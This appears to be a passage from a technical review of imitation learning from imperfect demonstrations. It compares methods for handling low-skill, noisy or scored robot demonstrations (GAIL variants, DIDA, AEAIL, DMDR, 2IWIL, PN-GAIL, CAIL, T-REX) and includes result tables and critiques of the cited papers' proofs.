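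Researchers have varied the quality of human data more directly with other kinds of learner. *RoboForge* (2026) reports training the same humanoid controller on raw motion-capture clips and on versions corrected to be physically possible. On two data sets, the controller learned faster and reached a higher final reward with the corrected clips. Such a reward normally measures how closely the robot follows its clips, so it may have been higher partly because the corrected movements were easier to follow.

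Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained cloned policies on demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced people remotely controlling a simulated robot arm. One task was to place a square nut on a rod. With 100 demonstrations, policies trained on experienced operators succeeded within 25 seconds 55% of the time, compared with 35% for those trained on inexperienced operators. With a limit of 100 seconds, the rates were 57% and 52%. Most of the loss was therefore slowness, which the policies had copied from their demonstrators. On a second task, moving a can between bins, extra time removed much less of the difference.

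Mixing the two groups' demonstrations hurt performance more than the quality of the inexperienced group's demonstrations would suggest. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on an equal mixture succeeded 47% of the time, five percentage points less than policies trained only on the inexperienced operators' demonstrations. The cloned policies could represent several distinct actions in the same state, so this result can't be explained by fitting a single bell curve to differing actions.

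Even combining demonstrations from the two experienced operators reduced success compared with training on the same number from just one of them. Differences in style can therefore reduce success even when every demonstrator is skilled. If the same is true of adversarial training, some of the drop in GAIL's performance in Pan and colleagues' tests may have come from combining two incompatible ways of moving, as well as from the weak policy being poor at the task.

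## Noise in actions and sensor readings

A skilled demonstrator can still produce a flawed recording, for example if a hand slips on the joystick or a loose cable scrambles the sensor readings. Noise differs from poor skill because the demonstrator knew the right behaviour, and the data may contain enough information to recover it. A learner could do better than its recordings without anyone grading them, but only if its assumption about how the errors arose is correct.

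### Slips that the environment responded to

When the environment responds to a demonstrator's slip, some policy can reproduce the resulting data, so GAIL learns to copy the slip. One way to avoid this is to reward the policy for departing from the data. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* presents ILDE, which does this by adding two exploration rewards to the discriminator's reward.

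Before training the policy, ILDE trains a model on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. The policy then receives a curiosity reward equal to the model's squared prediction error, which is largest in situations unlike those in the demonstrations. To encourage it to visit unusual states, the policy also receives a bonus of log(1 + d), where d is the distance from a state to one of its nearest neighbours in the current batch.

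The researchers tested ILDE on the video game BeamRider, with random actions replacing some of the demonstrator's. Demonstrations in their video-game experiments covered only a tenth of one life, or about 70 state-action pairs on BeamRider.

| Probability of a random action | ILDE's average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11,453 |
| 0.01 | 12,353 |
| 0.05 | 8,893 |
| 0.1 | 9,935 |
| 0.3 | 9,728 |
| 0.5 | 10,735 |

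ILDE scored more than four times as much at every noise level as the demonstrator did without noise (1,918). Its scores did not decline steadily as noise increased. They varied about as much as they did when the researchers changed the weight of the curiosity reward, which produced scores from 8,973 to 12,600.

However, the discriminator probably contributed little to these scores. With clean recordings, ILDE averaged 11,453 both with and without the discriminator's reward, while a policy trained on that reward alone scored 91. Noise could therefore have made the discriminator useless without affecting the scores.

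The curiosity model depends on the recordings, but random actions don't necessarily harm it. If the recording stores the action that was carried out, it correctly shows the result of that action, even if the action was a mistake.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that exploration earns a high score on BeamRider, but weak evidence that adversarial imitation tolerates slips. It covers one game, and the researchers did not tune ILDE for the noisy data. They also acknowledge that ILDE assumes the task rewards novelty. ILDE should fail at holding a full cup level, for example, because spilling the drink would produce new states and earn a bonus. It also cannot correct a joystick that always pulls slightly left, because the discriminator would reward the pull and the exploration rewards would not specifically discourage it.

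### Why altered records defeat GAIL

In the model of recording noise that Huang and colleagues used to develop DIDA, a true state s becomes s̃ = As + B. Besides Gaussian noise and reordered coordinates, they test two other kinds of matrix A:

- **Normal noise** fills A with random numbers from a bell curve, so each recorded coordinate is a random combination of the true ones.
- **Doubly stochastic noise** uses non-negative entries, with every row and column summing to 1, so each recorded coordinate is a weighted average of the true ones.

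They argue that GAIL can cope only with small Gaussian noise. Its policy acts in the real environment, where states are unaltered, so it can match the recordings only if the expert would produce the altered pair (s̃, a) about as often as the true pair (s, a). Their proof relates the two by

p_E(s̃, a) = p_E(s, a) · [π_E(a|s̃) / π_E(a|s)] · |A⁻¹|

The ratio in brackets is close to 1 if the expert would act similarly in the true and altered states. The last factor, a determinant, measures how much undoing the noise stretches or squeezes the space of states, and it equals 1 for additive noise.

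The last factor in the formula is wrong and should be the ratio of how often the expert visits s̃ to how often it visits s. For example, reordering coordinates doesn't stretch the space, so the determinant has absolute value 1, but swapping a robot's height with its speed can produce a state that the robot can never reach. Such states give the discriminator a cue that no policy can remove, so the corrected formula supports the conclusion more strongly.

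Huang and colleagues tested GAIL and DIDA on two simulated robots, with three trials per result. The expert's return was 1,814 on Hopper and 123 on Swimmer. For the combined noise, they split the data into four parts and altered each differently.

| Recording noise | Hopper, GAIL | Hopper, DIDA | Swimmer, GAIL | Swimmer, DIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,708 | 1,311 | 120 | 121 |
| Gaussian | 455 | 2,284 | 44 | 72 |
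| Reordered coordinates | 316 | 2,248 | 38 | 93 |
| Doubly stochastic | 447 | 1,599 | 70 | 74 |
| Normal | 459 | 1,272 | 21 | 40 |
| Combined | 402 | 2,341 | 49 | 62 |

Every kind of noise in the table reduced GAIL's return substantially. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut its return on Hopper by about 73%. This is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, in which GAIL performed well at a standard deviation of 0.1 and deteriorated at 0.5 and 1.0. The amount of noise GAIL can tolerate therefore seems to depend on the task or the training set-up.

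### Removing the cue with a second discriminator

DIDA tries to remove the noise from the discriminator's input. An encoder turns each state into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and two discriminators work only with embeddings. The noise discriminator predicts whether an embedding came from a noisy recording or from the learner's clean experience. The policy discriminator predicts whether the embeddings of two consecutive states came from the expert, and supplies the policy's reward.

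DIDA trains its encoder to produce embeddings that help the policy discriminator and hinder the noise discriminator. It reverses the sign of the noise discriminator's gradient before passing it to the encoder, so each update removes information that would reveal the noise. Ideally, the embeddings keep only what distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

All the expert data are noisy and all the learner's data are clean, so the policy discriminator could tell them apart by detecting noise alone. DIDA therefore creates a third data set, the anchor buffer, by shuffling the noisy expert records into a random order. The anchor data no longer form sensible sequences but are as noisy as the expert data, so noise can't distinguish the two.

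The policy discriminator learns to separate expert embeddings from a mixture of anchor and learner embeddings. For this mixture, DIDA favours learner embeddings that the noise discriminator tends to misclassify as noisy. DIDA includes the most learner data when the noise discriminator's accuracy is two thirds, the accuracy it would get by labelling everything noisy.

The anchor buffer has a weakness, because shuffling changes only the order of the expert's states. Training on the buffer can make the policy discriminator favor states that follow each other naturally, but even a clumsy policy produces those. The discriminator therefore has to learn the difference between skilled and clumsy movement mainly from the learner's own data.

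DIDA did better than GAIL in every noisy test. On Hopper, though, it scored higher with most kinds of noise than with clean data, and in three cases higher than the expert, which removing noise can't explain. DIDA's reward is never negative, so a policy can collect more of it by staying upright longer, which Hopper's true reward also favours.

Swimmer is a better test because its episodes have a fixed length. DIDA recovered 32% to 76% of the expert's return there, compared with 17% to 57% for GAIL. The methods were nearly tied under doubly stochastic noise.

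DIDA assumes that the noise is a fixed linear change to the state and is irrelevant to the task. Huang and colleagues leave to future work noise that is nonlinear, varies over time or affects task-relevant information. DIDA would probably fail, for example, if the expert's speedometer always read 10% low. When the expert drives at 100 km/h, the recordings show 90. A learner that drives at 90 matches them, so unless something else in the state reveals the true speed, neither discriminator can detect the error and training converges to the wrong speed.

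Doubly stochastic noise can also destroy the information DIDA needs. If every entry of A is 1/n, where n is the number of coordinates, each recorded coordinate is the average of all the true ones, so no encoder can recover the original state.

### Replacing the classifier with an auto-encoder

Instead of removing the noise, a method could make the reward less sensitive to small differences. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replace the discriminator with an auto-encoder, a network that encodes its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Their method, AEAIL, gives each state-action pair the reward

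r(x) = 1 / (1 + ‖x′ − x‖²)

where x′ is the reconstruction of x. A perfect reconstruction earns 1, and the reward falls towards 0 as the error grows. The auto-encoder learns to reconstruct the demonstrations well and the policy's pairs badly, so training is still adversarial.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a cart that has to balance a pole. Suppose the expert's cart always moves at a speed of 2 and the learner's always moves at 1.9, with everything else the same. An ideal classifier can separate the two perfectly, so GAIL's reward would be 0, the same as at a speed of 1. An auto-encoder that always reconstructs the speed as 2 gives a reward of 0.99 at 1.9 and 0.50 at 1, so the learner is rewarded for getting closer to the expert's speed.

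The same auto-encoder would tolerate sensor noise. If the recorded speeds are scattered around 2, a learner that moves at exactly 2 still gets the full reward. But adversarial training tends to reduce this tolerance, because it trains the auto-encoder to reconstruct the learner's pairs badly. AEAIL limits the size of the network's weights, which helps keep its reward from changing abruptly between similar pairs.

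The researchers added Gaussian noise to the expert data, with a scale of 0.3 on four robots and 0.03 on Ant and Humanoid, which are more sensitive. They compared AEAIL with a version of GAIL over five runs:

| Robot | Expert | GAIL, clean | GAIL, noisy | AEAIL, clean | AEAIL, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,865 | 4,259 | 3,358 | 4,810 | 4,149 |
| Hopper | 3,195 | 3,152 | 1,361 | 3,125 | 2,935 |
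| Swimmer | 142 | 106 | 93 | 111 | 85 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,194 | 6,964 | 3,148 | 7,458 | 7,017 |
| Ant | 5,731 | 4,998 | 3,353 | 5,394 | 5,204 |
| Humanoid | 5,188 | 3,257 | 1,110 | 4,717 | 3,721 |

On a scale where the expert scores 1, AEAIL's average fell from 0.92 to 0.81 when the data became noisy, while GAIL's fell from 0.83 to about 0.49. The best competing method on noisy data scored 0.54 and was based on PWIL, which uses a fixed measure of similarity to the demonstrations instead of an adversarial network. PWIL lost only 4% of its return on Walker2d, compared with AEAIL's 14%, so an auto-encoder isn't the only way to tolerate noise. However, PWIL lost 85% on Ant.

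AEAIL's objective is a form of Wasserstein distance, which might also explain its success. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a version that uses GAIL's objective but sets the discriminator's output to exp(−‖x′ − x‖²). On noisy data, this version scored 45% above the best competing method, compared with 51% for standard AEAIL, so most of the benefit seems to come from the auto-encoder.

It's less clear that the auto-encoder works by compressing away the noise. Its hidden layers had 100 units each, and a state-action pair on Swimmer contains only 10 numbers, so the network had room to reproduce all of them, including the noise. Swimmer was also the one robot on which AEAIL did worse than GAIL with noisy data.

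AEAIL is best suited to small errors that are centred on the true value. It should struggle when success depends on a small difference. If a gripper has to close to a width of 2.0 to hold an object and drops it at 2.1, the auto-encoder in the cart example would still give the failed grip 99% of the full reward. A constant offset in the recordings would also be a problem, because the offset behaviour would get the highest reward.

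### Cleaning the data before training

A developer can also repair the recordings and leave the learner unchanged. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) do this with a method called DMDR. They assume that noise affects states and actions independently, and that most states and most actions are clean.

DMDR trains one auto-encoder on the states and another on the actions. It then compares the density of the data around each encoded record with the density around that record's neighbours. A record in an unusually sparse spot compared with its neighbours is probably an outlier. This local comparison helps to keep rare but essential actions, such as closing a gripper, which an auto-encoder alone might reconstruct badly and reject.

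DMDR labels the most normal-looking half of the states as clean, and does the same for the actions. It then trains two diffusion models on the pairs in which both parts are labelled clean. One restores a noisy state using its clean action, and the other restores a noisy action using its clean state. Another network estimates how noisy each suspect record is, so DMDR can leave nearly clean records alone. DMDR discards pairs in which both parts look noisy.

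Chen and colleagues tested DMDR on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a target. They corrupted 20% of the states and 20% of the actions in 10,000 state-action pairs. Behavioural cloning succeeded 44% of the time with the noisy data and 91% with the restored data. A more flexible cloned policy, itself a diffusion model, improved from 26% to 97%. The gains were smaller on other tasks, such as rotating a block with a simulated hand, where cloning improved from 46% to 52% with 40% noise.

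Poor restoration of noisy demonstrations can be worse than none. On a two-legged walking robot, behavioral cloning earned a return of 4,457 from the noisy data and 5,066 after full restoration. When the researchers replaced the noise estimate with a fixed amount, the restoration model changed records too much or too little, and the return fell to 2,703.

The results are also sensitive to the choice to trust half the data. On the robot-arm task, trusting 80% of the records gave a success rate of 71%, even though 80% were clean, so the filter must have let some noisy records through. Trusting 40% reduced success to 33%, perhaps because too few examples remained to train the restoration models.

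DMDR's benefit also depended on the type of noise. These are the success rates for behavioural cloning on the robot-arm task:

| Noise in the corrupted records | Noisy data | Restored data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 44% | 91% |
| Laplacian (more extreme errors) | 54% | 87% |
| Uniform | 75% | 72% |
| Gaussian, shifted by 0.4 | 9% | 76% |
| Uniform, shifted by 0.4 | 0% | 36% |

DMDR did not help with uniform noise. Chen and colleagues explain that such noise spreads records evenly, so the corrupted ones aren't in unusually sparse regions.

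In the shifted-noise experiments, the shift applied only to the corrupted records, so the results don't show whether DMDR can correct a sensor or motor reading that is biased in every record. If a faulty logger added 0.4 to every action, the distances between the recorded actions would stay the same. The filter would not detect the bias, and the restoration models would learn the biased actions as normal.

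Chen and colleagues tested DMDR only with methods that learn from a fixed data set, so its value for adversarial imitation is unknown. A cloned policy can tolerate small errors in the restored states, but a discriminator might learn to use traces of the restoration to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour. DMDR also doesn't address poor skill, since an accurate recording of a bad decision may look normal.

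### Noise that appears only after training

A policy trained on clean demonstrations can still receive noisy sensor readings after deployment. The noise gives the policy wrong information about its current state, but doesn't change what it learns to imitate. *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem.

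Their remedy is to make the discriminator or the policy locally Lipschitz, which means that its output can change only by a limited amount when the state changes slightly. For each training pair, they search for the small disturbance δ that changes the discriminator's output most, then add a penalty proportional to

|D(s + δ, a) − D(s, a)|

A similar penalty can be applied directly to the policy, using a measure of how much its action probabilities change.

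Memarian and colleagues also prove a link between a smooth reward and a smooth optimal value function, which gives the best total future reward available after each action. If the reward's slope is at most L and the state has N coordinates, the slope of the value function is at most

√N · L · Σ_k (γC)^k

where C limits how much the effect of a disturbance on later rewards can grow with each step. The sum is finite only if γC is below 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, C has to be below about 1.01, and a robot that is losing its balance may exceed that. A smooth value function also doesn't guarantee a smooth policy, because a tiny change in state can switch which of two nearly equal actions is better.

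In tests on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the policy's observations after training. Both penalties produced policies that withstood this noise better than policies from ordinary GAIL or from GAIL trained with artificial noise in its observations.

The experiments used clean training data, so they don't show that the method can learn from noisy demonstrations, though a smoother discriminator might overlook small recording errors. The method also assumes that the right actions in nearby states are similar. This assumption fails when a car is heading straight at a tree, because the car should steer left if it is slightly to the left and right if it is slightly to the right. A policy whose steering angle can change only gradually between these positions has to steer almost straight ahead somewhere in the middle.

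## Using human scores, rankings and clean examples

People can tell a learner which demonstrations are good by scoring individual state-action pairs, ranking whole demonstrations, or picking out a few they trust. Judging every pair in a large data set takes too long, so most of the methods in this section generalize from a small number of judgements to many demonstrations.

### Reweighting the data to recover the expert

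By Bayes' rule, the confidence score, or the probability that a pair x came from the expert, is c(x) = α p_E(x)/p(x). Rearranging this gives

p_E(x) = c(x) p(x) / α

A learner has samples from p, and the average score estimates α. It can therefore turn an average over the mixed data into an average over the expert's data by giving each pair the weight c(x)/α. Wu and colleagues put this weight into GAIL's objective and called the method two-step importance weighting imitation learning, or 2IWIL:

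min over θ, max over D of E_{x∼p}[(c(x)/α) log D(x)] + E_{x∼p_θ}[log(1 − D(x))]

(The paper's D is 1 − D in this report's notation.) The ideal discriminator is then p_E/(p_E + p_θ) and the reward is log(1 + p_E/p_θ), the same as if the expert had supplied all the data.

At the junction where the expert turns left 90% of the time, the novice 40%, and α is 0.8, a left turn has a score of 0.9 and a right turn 0.4. The resulting weights, 1.125 and 0.5, change the 80/20 split in the data into the expert's 90/10. The policy still learns to turn right 10% of the time, because the scores measure how likely a turn is to have come from the expert, not how good the turn is.

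This only works for pairs that have scores. If people score 20% of the data, 2IWIL first trains a classifier to predict the rest. With every pair scored, the classifier g would minimise

E[c(x) ℓ(g(x)) + (1 − c(x)) ℓ(−g(x))]

where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) is a loss that shrinks as z grows. A pair with a score of 0.9 counts as 90% of an expert example and 10% of a non-expert one, and 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts the output back into a score.

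To make use of the unscored pairs, Wu and colleagues rely on the fact that both groups come from the same distribution, so the average of ℓ(−g) should be the same in each. They subtract β times this average over the scored pairs and add β times the average over the unscored ones:

R(g) = E_scored[c ℓ(g) + (1 − c − β) ℓ(−g)] + β E_unscored[ℓ(−g)]

The estimate has the same expected value for any β, but a well-chosen β lowers its variance. Wu and colleagues set β to the unscored fraction of the data, which is 0.8 when people have scored 20% of the data.

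With few samples, this correction can backfire. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PN-GAIL* that when β is 0.8, the coefficient 1 − c − β is negative for any scored pair with c above 0.2. The classifier can then lower its loss by pushing the predicted score of such a pair towards 1. An unscored pair contributes only ℓ(−g) to the loss, which pushes its predicted score towards 0. They measured the average error in the predicted scores on Wu and colleagues' data, and found it was 0.21 for Ant and 0.36 for Swimmer, which had just 5 scored pairs and 20 unscored ones.

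Liu and colleagues added a matching correction for ℓ(g), which cut the error to 0.06 on Ant and 0.29 on Swimmer. They also clipped the combined corrections to within 0.01 of zero on most tasks. The unscored pairs therefore have very little influence on the loss, so the new classifier may be more accurate mainly because it learns almost entirely from the scored pairs.

### Adding the non-expert to the policy's side

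Any error in the predicted scores carries over into 2IWIL's second step. Wu and colleagues' other method, IC-GAIL, does without the classifier. It leaves the non-expert behaviour in the data and mixes the same behaviour into the policy's samples:

p′(x) = α p_θ(x) + (1 − α) p_N(x)

The demonstrations' distribution p has the same form with p_E in place of p_θ, so p′ equals p only if p_θ equals p_E. The learner can't sample from p_N directly, but it can weight each scored pair by (1 − c)/(1 − α), which has the same effect. Running GAIL on p and p′ gives the objective

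E_{x∼p}[log D] + α E_{x∼p_θ}[log(1 − D)] + E_scored[(1 − c) log(1 − D)]

and, with an ideal discriminator, the reward

log(1 + [α p_E + (1 − α) p_N] / [α p_θ + (1 − α) p_N])

When α is small, the p_N terms dominate both halves of the fraction. The fraction is then close to 1 and the reward close to log 2 whatever the policy does. Suppose the policy at the junction turns left half the time, and the expert and novice behave as before:

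| Expert share | IC-GAIL, left | IC-GAIL, right | 2IWIL, left | 2IWIL, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 0.18 |

At an expert share of 10%, IC-GAIL's incentive to turn left almost disappears, while 2IWIL's is unchanged. IC-GAIL's reward doesn't flatten for pairs that the novice never produces, because p_N is zero for them, so the problem only affects behaviour that the expert and novice share.

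Wu and colleagues limited the flattening by giving the policy a weight of at least 0.7 in p′, whatever the true α. This changes the training target. In their experiments α was about one third, and solving p = 0.7 p_θ + 0.3 p_N gives p_θ = 0.48 p_E + 0.52 p_N. In theory, then, the version they tested should copy non-expert behaviour slightly more than half the time. They acknowledge the bias and still report near-optimal policies on four tasks, so the proof that IC-GAIL recovers the expert can't explain those results.

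### Results with simulated judges

Wu and colleagues tested 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on their data from three policies, using a classifier to score the data, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Both methods beat plain GAIL by a wide margin on most tasks. 2IWIL learned faster, but IC-GAIL tended to perform better by the end of training.

GAIL trained only on the scored pairs did better with the weights than without them on every task, so the scores were useful. Even with the weights, it didn't match the two new methods, which both improved as they received more unscored pairs, so the unscored data helped too.

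The gains on Walker2d were smaller. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the optimal one, weighted GAIL trained on the scored pairs alone reached only 0.2, compared with at least 0.4 on the other tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the scores contained too little information. If so, the number of scores wasn't the problem, since Walker2d had 400 scored pairs and Ant had only 120.

They also added Gaussian noise to the scores on Ant, which is an easier test than a human judge would provide, and both methods still performed well. This is expected, because each score enters the objectives as a simple multiplier and independent errors average out.

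The simulated judge had another advantage. It was a classifier trained on the demonstrations, so its scores estimated the quantity the theory requires, which is the probability that an action came from the expert. People may find that probability hard to give because it depends on how much of the data the expert supplied. At the junction, a left turn has a score of 0.9 when the expert supplied 80% of the data, but 0.2 when the expert supplied 10%, because most left turns then come from the novice. A passenger who thinks left is the right way to go would probably give it a high score in both cases.

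### When the scores measure quality

PN-GAIL, or positive-negative GAIL, is Liu and colleagues' attempt to fix what they see as a flaw in 2IWIL. They argue that 2IWIL over-rewards actions that are common in the data, even when those actions have low scores. In PN-GAIL, each demonstration counts partly as a positive example and partly as a negative one:

max over D of E_{x∼p}[c log D + (1 − c) log(1 − D)] + E_{x∼p_θ}[log(1 − D)]

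The ideal discriminator is D* = c p/(p + p_θ), which gives the reward

log( (p + p_θ) / ((1 − c) p + p_θ) )

This reward can't exceed −log(1 − c) for a pair with score c, however common the pair is in the data. The cap is 0.22 for a score of 0.2 and 1.61 for a score of 0.8. 2IWIL's reward has no such cap.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the flaw with two actions in one state. The first, x1, appears five times as often as the second, x2, but x1 has a score of 0.2 and x2 has a score of 0.8. For a policy that picks each action half the time, the rewards are:

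| Action | Share of the data | Score | 2IWIL's reward | PN-GAIL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 83% | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| x2 | 17% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

2IWIL favours x1 and PN-GAIL favours x2. Liu and colleagues consider x2 clearly better, so they count this against 2IWIL.

But if the scores are what 2IWIL assumes, its preference for x1 is correct. The x1 choices are 83% of the data and have a score of 0.2, so the expert's x1 choices make up 16.7% of the data. The x2 choices are the other 17% and have a score of 0.8, so the expert's x2 choices make up 13.3%. The expert therefore chose x1 about 56% of the time, and a policy that chooses it 50% of the time should choose it slightly more often. Most x1 choices came from the non-expert because the non-expert supplied 70% of the data.

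PN-GAIL would miss the expert in this case. Its two rewards become equal when the policy chooses x1 28% of the time, half as often as the expert does. More generally, equal rewards require

p_θ = 2 p_E − p

provided the right-hand side is never negative. The policy overshoots the expert by as much as the expert differs from the data. Liu and colleagues prove that their objective pushes the policy away from non-expert behaviour, and conclude that PN-GAIL can learn an optimal policy. The formula shows that the push usually goes too far to recover the expert, although it does recover the expert if the two demonstrators never produce the same pair. Overshooting can also help. At the junction with 80% left turns in the data and a 90% expert, PN-GAIL would always turn left, which is an improvement if left is the better turn.

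The objection to 2IWIL does hold if the scores measure how good each action is. Suppose the two actions score 0.2 and 0.8. 2IWIL multiplies each score by the action's frequency, so a common bad action can outweigh a rare good one, and the policy chooses the worse action 56% of the time. With PN-GAIL, it does so 28% of the time, which is better but still far from ideal.

Liu and colleagues ran a test of this second kind on Pendulum, a task of swinging a pendulum upright. They used four times as many demonstrations from a partly trained policy as from an optimal one, and used normalised rewards as the scores. They report that PN-GAIL learned a near-optimal policy while GAIL, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL failed. "Near-optimal" may overstate the result, because in a further comparison on the same data PN-GAIL's average return was −466, about 68% of the way from a random policy (−1,201) to the optimal one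 (−117). The reward-based scores also gave the learner some of the information that imitation learning is supposed to do without.

For the other five tasks, Liu and colleagues reused Wu and colleagues' demonstrations and scores, and PN-GAIL again had the highest return on all five. Those scores were estimated probabilities, so the argument about common actions doesn't explain PN-GAIL's lead on these tasks. Removing either the new objective or the new classifier reduced performance. The cap on the reward may also have helped, since Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that capping GAIL's reward prevented many failed runs even with clean data.

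Liu and colleagues found that neither 2IWIL nor IC-GAIL outperformed plain GAIL on Walker2d, even though Wu and colleagues had found a small gain on the same data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the low average score of the demonstrations. The two papers together give little reason to expect 2IWIL to help on that task.

PN-GAIL needed surprisingly few scores. Its return fell only slightly when Liu and colleagues cut the scored fraction from 20% to 1% on Ant and to 3% on Hopper. If those data sets were as large as the ones in the main tests, the reduced fractions amounted to six scored pairs on Ant and three on Hopper. That is too few to measure the quality of behaviour across a whole task, but it may be enough for the learner to identify the good policy among a few distinct ones.

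### Learning weights from a ranking

Saying which of two recordings is better is easier than giving either one a probability. It also avoids a problem raised in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, that a cautious judge may score the same demonstration lower than an optimistic judge would.

That paper's method, CAIL, uses a ranking of a few trajectories to learn a weight w(x) for every demonstrated pair. It trains AIRL on the weighted demonstrations, and AIRL's discriminator contains a reward estimate. Summing this estimate along a ranked trajectory gives the trajectory's predicted return. If trajectory i ranks above trajectory j but has a lower predicted return, CAIL's ranking loss increases by the difference.

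The weights don't appear in the ranking loss, so CAIL has to work out how they affect it. Each round has three steps:

1. CAIL makes a trial update of the discriminator, using the current weights.
2. It computes the ranking loss after the trial update, then differentiates back through that update to find how each weight affected the loss. It changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.
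3. It discards the trial update and makes a real one with the new weights.

A pair gains weight if paying more attention to it would help the discriminator to put the ranked trajectories in the right order.

The researchers prove that the ranking loss never increases from one round to the next if the learning rate is small enough and the updates that improve imitation also tend to improve the ranking. The second condition is a strong assumption, because it requires the two objectives to agree already. The proof also covers only the ranking loss, not the policy's return. Many reward functions would put ten trajectories in the right order, and some of them would train a bad policy.

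In the experiments, the researchers ranked 5% of the trajectories, or ten out of 200. On Reacher and Ant, five policies ranging from poor to near-optimal supplied equal amounts of data. On a simulated and a real robot arm, which had to carry a bottle past an obstacle, the researchers made the demonstrations by hand, including some collisions. These are the average returns after training:

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
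|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −63 | −34 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −121 | −52 |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 | 1,526 | −350 | −550 |
| AIRL | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237 | −598 |
| GAIL | −60.9 | 998 | −528 | −533 |
| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 | −1,934 | −2,004 |
| D-REX | −78.1 | −2,468 | −1,817 | −1,538 |
| Reference policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 |

CAIL came first on all four tasks, although its lead over 2IWIL on Ant and the simulated arm could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.10). It also did best on Ant without the optimal policy's demonstrations, so it doesn't need optimal data.

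The comparison puts 2IWIL and IC-GAIL at a disadvantage. Both need scores, so the researchers converted the ranking into evenly spaced scores, from 1 for the best trajectory to 0 for the worst. If two of the ten ranked trajectories were excellent and eight were terrible, the third best would still get 0.78. The result shows that a ranking is a poor substitute for scores, but it doesn't show that CAIL would beat 2IWIL if each had the information it was designed for.

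Liu and colleagues ran the reverse comparison, building rankings from scores. On Ant, with ten times as much data from a partly trained policy as from an optimal one, PN-GAIL averaged 2,960 (standard deviation 851) and CAIL averaged 2,337 (standard deviation 735). Given that spread, the result isn't strong evidence for either method.

On Reacher, CAIL performed almost as well with a small ranking as with a large one. Its return was −8.0 with two ranked trajectories (one comparison) and −7.8 with all 200 (19,900 comparisons). AIRL, which had no ranking, scored −25.9. One comparison therefore seems to have provided nearly all the benefit, much as one verified turn was enough to tell the expert from the novice at the junction. Reacher's demonstrations may be unusually easy to tell apart, because in the bad ones the arm spins around without ever reaching the target.

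### Fitting a reward and giving up on matching

A weighted data set still limits what the policy can learn. If a driver brakes too late in every recording, no choice of weights will produce an example of braking on time.

T-REX (Brown et al., 2019) fits a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked trajectories, then trains a policy on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't have to resemble the demonstrations. If drivers brake earlier in the higher-ranked recordings, the fitted reward may keep rising for even earlier braking, and the policy can end up better than any of its demonstrators.

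The drawback is that nothing keeps the policy close to behaviour that people have judged. The fitted reward can be badly wrong in situations that the ranked trajectories don't cover, and reinforcement learning will train the policy to exploit any error that yields a high reward. This may explain why T-REX scored −1,868 on Ant. Liu and colleagues got −1,858 in their own test, where a random policy would score about −72.

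Researchers with a rival method ran both tests, and the CAIL experiments gave T-REX only ten ranked trajectories. With all 200 trajectories ranked, T-REX's return on Reacher improved from −82 to −27, close to 2IWIL's −25, though with a standard deviation of 37. T-REX appears to need many more rankings than CAIL, probably because it must learn a reward for the whole task from them, while CAIL uses them only to adjust the weights on existing data.

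D-REX, a later method from the same group, removes the human judge. It adds increasing amounts of noise to the demonstrated behaviour and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. That assumption is reasonable if the demonstrator is competent, but if a recording shows a driver heading steadily for a wall, random steering might be an improvement, and the ranking would be backwards. Both the CAIL paper and Liu and colleagues point out this weakness, and D-REX did very badly in their tests, which included data from weak policies.

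Some later methods combine the two approaches. According to Pan and colleagues, PAIL learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, then uses that reward to reweight the demonstrations and add the learner's own best trajectories to them. The data set can then improve as the policy does, so the quality of the original demonstrations no longer limits the policy.

### Borrowing scores from another environment

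People can sometimes judge behaviour more easily in another setting, such as a simulator. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) train a predictor on scored demonstrations from one robot and use it to score demonstrations from another.

The two robots have different states and actions, so each gets its own encoder, which turns a state-action pair into a code. The researchers first train the source robot's encoder and a shared decoder to predict the known scores. They then train the target robot's encoder against a set of discriminators until the discriminators can't distinguish the two robots' codes. Some discriminators compare short sequences of codes, which preserves the order of events. In making a burger, for example, placing the bottom bun and placing the top bun may look alike as single steps, but only the first comes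 before the filling. Other discriminators compare the predicted scores. The decoder then scores the target robot's demonstrations, and GAIL trains on the demonstrations weighted by those scores.

| Source and target | Plain GAIL | Transferred scores | True scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-joint to two-joint Reacher, return | −47.1 | −39.5 | −28.7 |
| Four-legged to five-legged Ant, return | 508 | 1,556 | 1,623 |
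| Seven-joint to five-joint arm, success | 43% | 93% | 100% |
| The same arms, harder version, success | 21% | 52% | 60% |

Transferred scores provided most of the benefit of true ones on every task except Reacher, where they provided about 40% of it. In the easier arm test, both robots' states included the position of the hand, which gave the encoders a shared feature to use.

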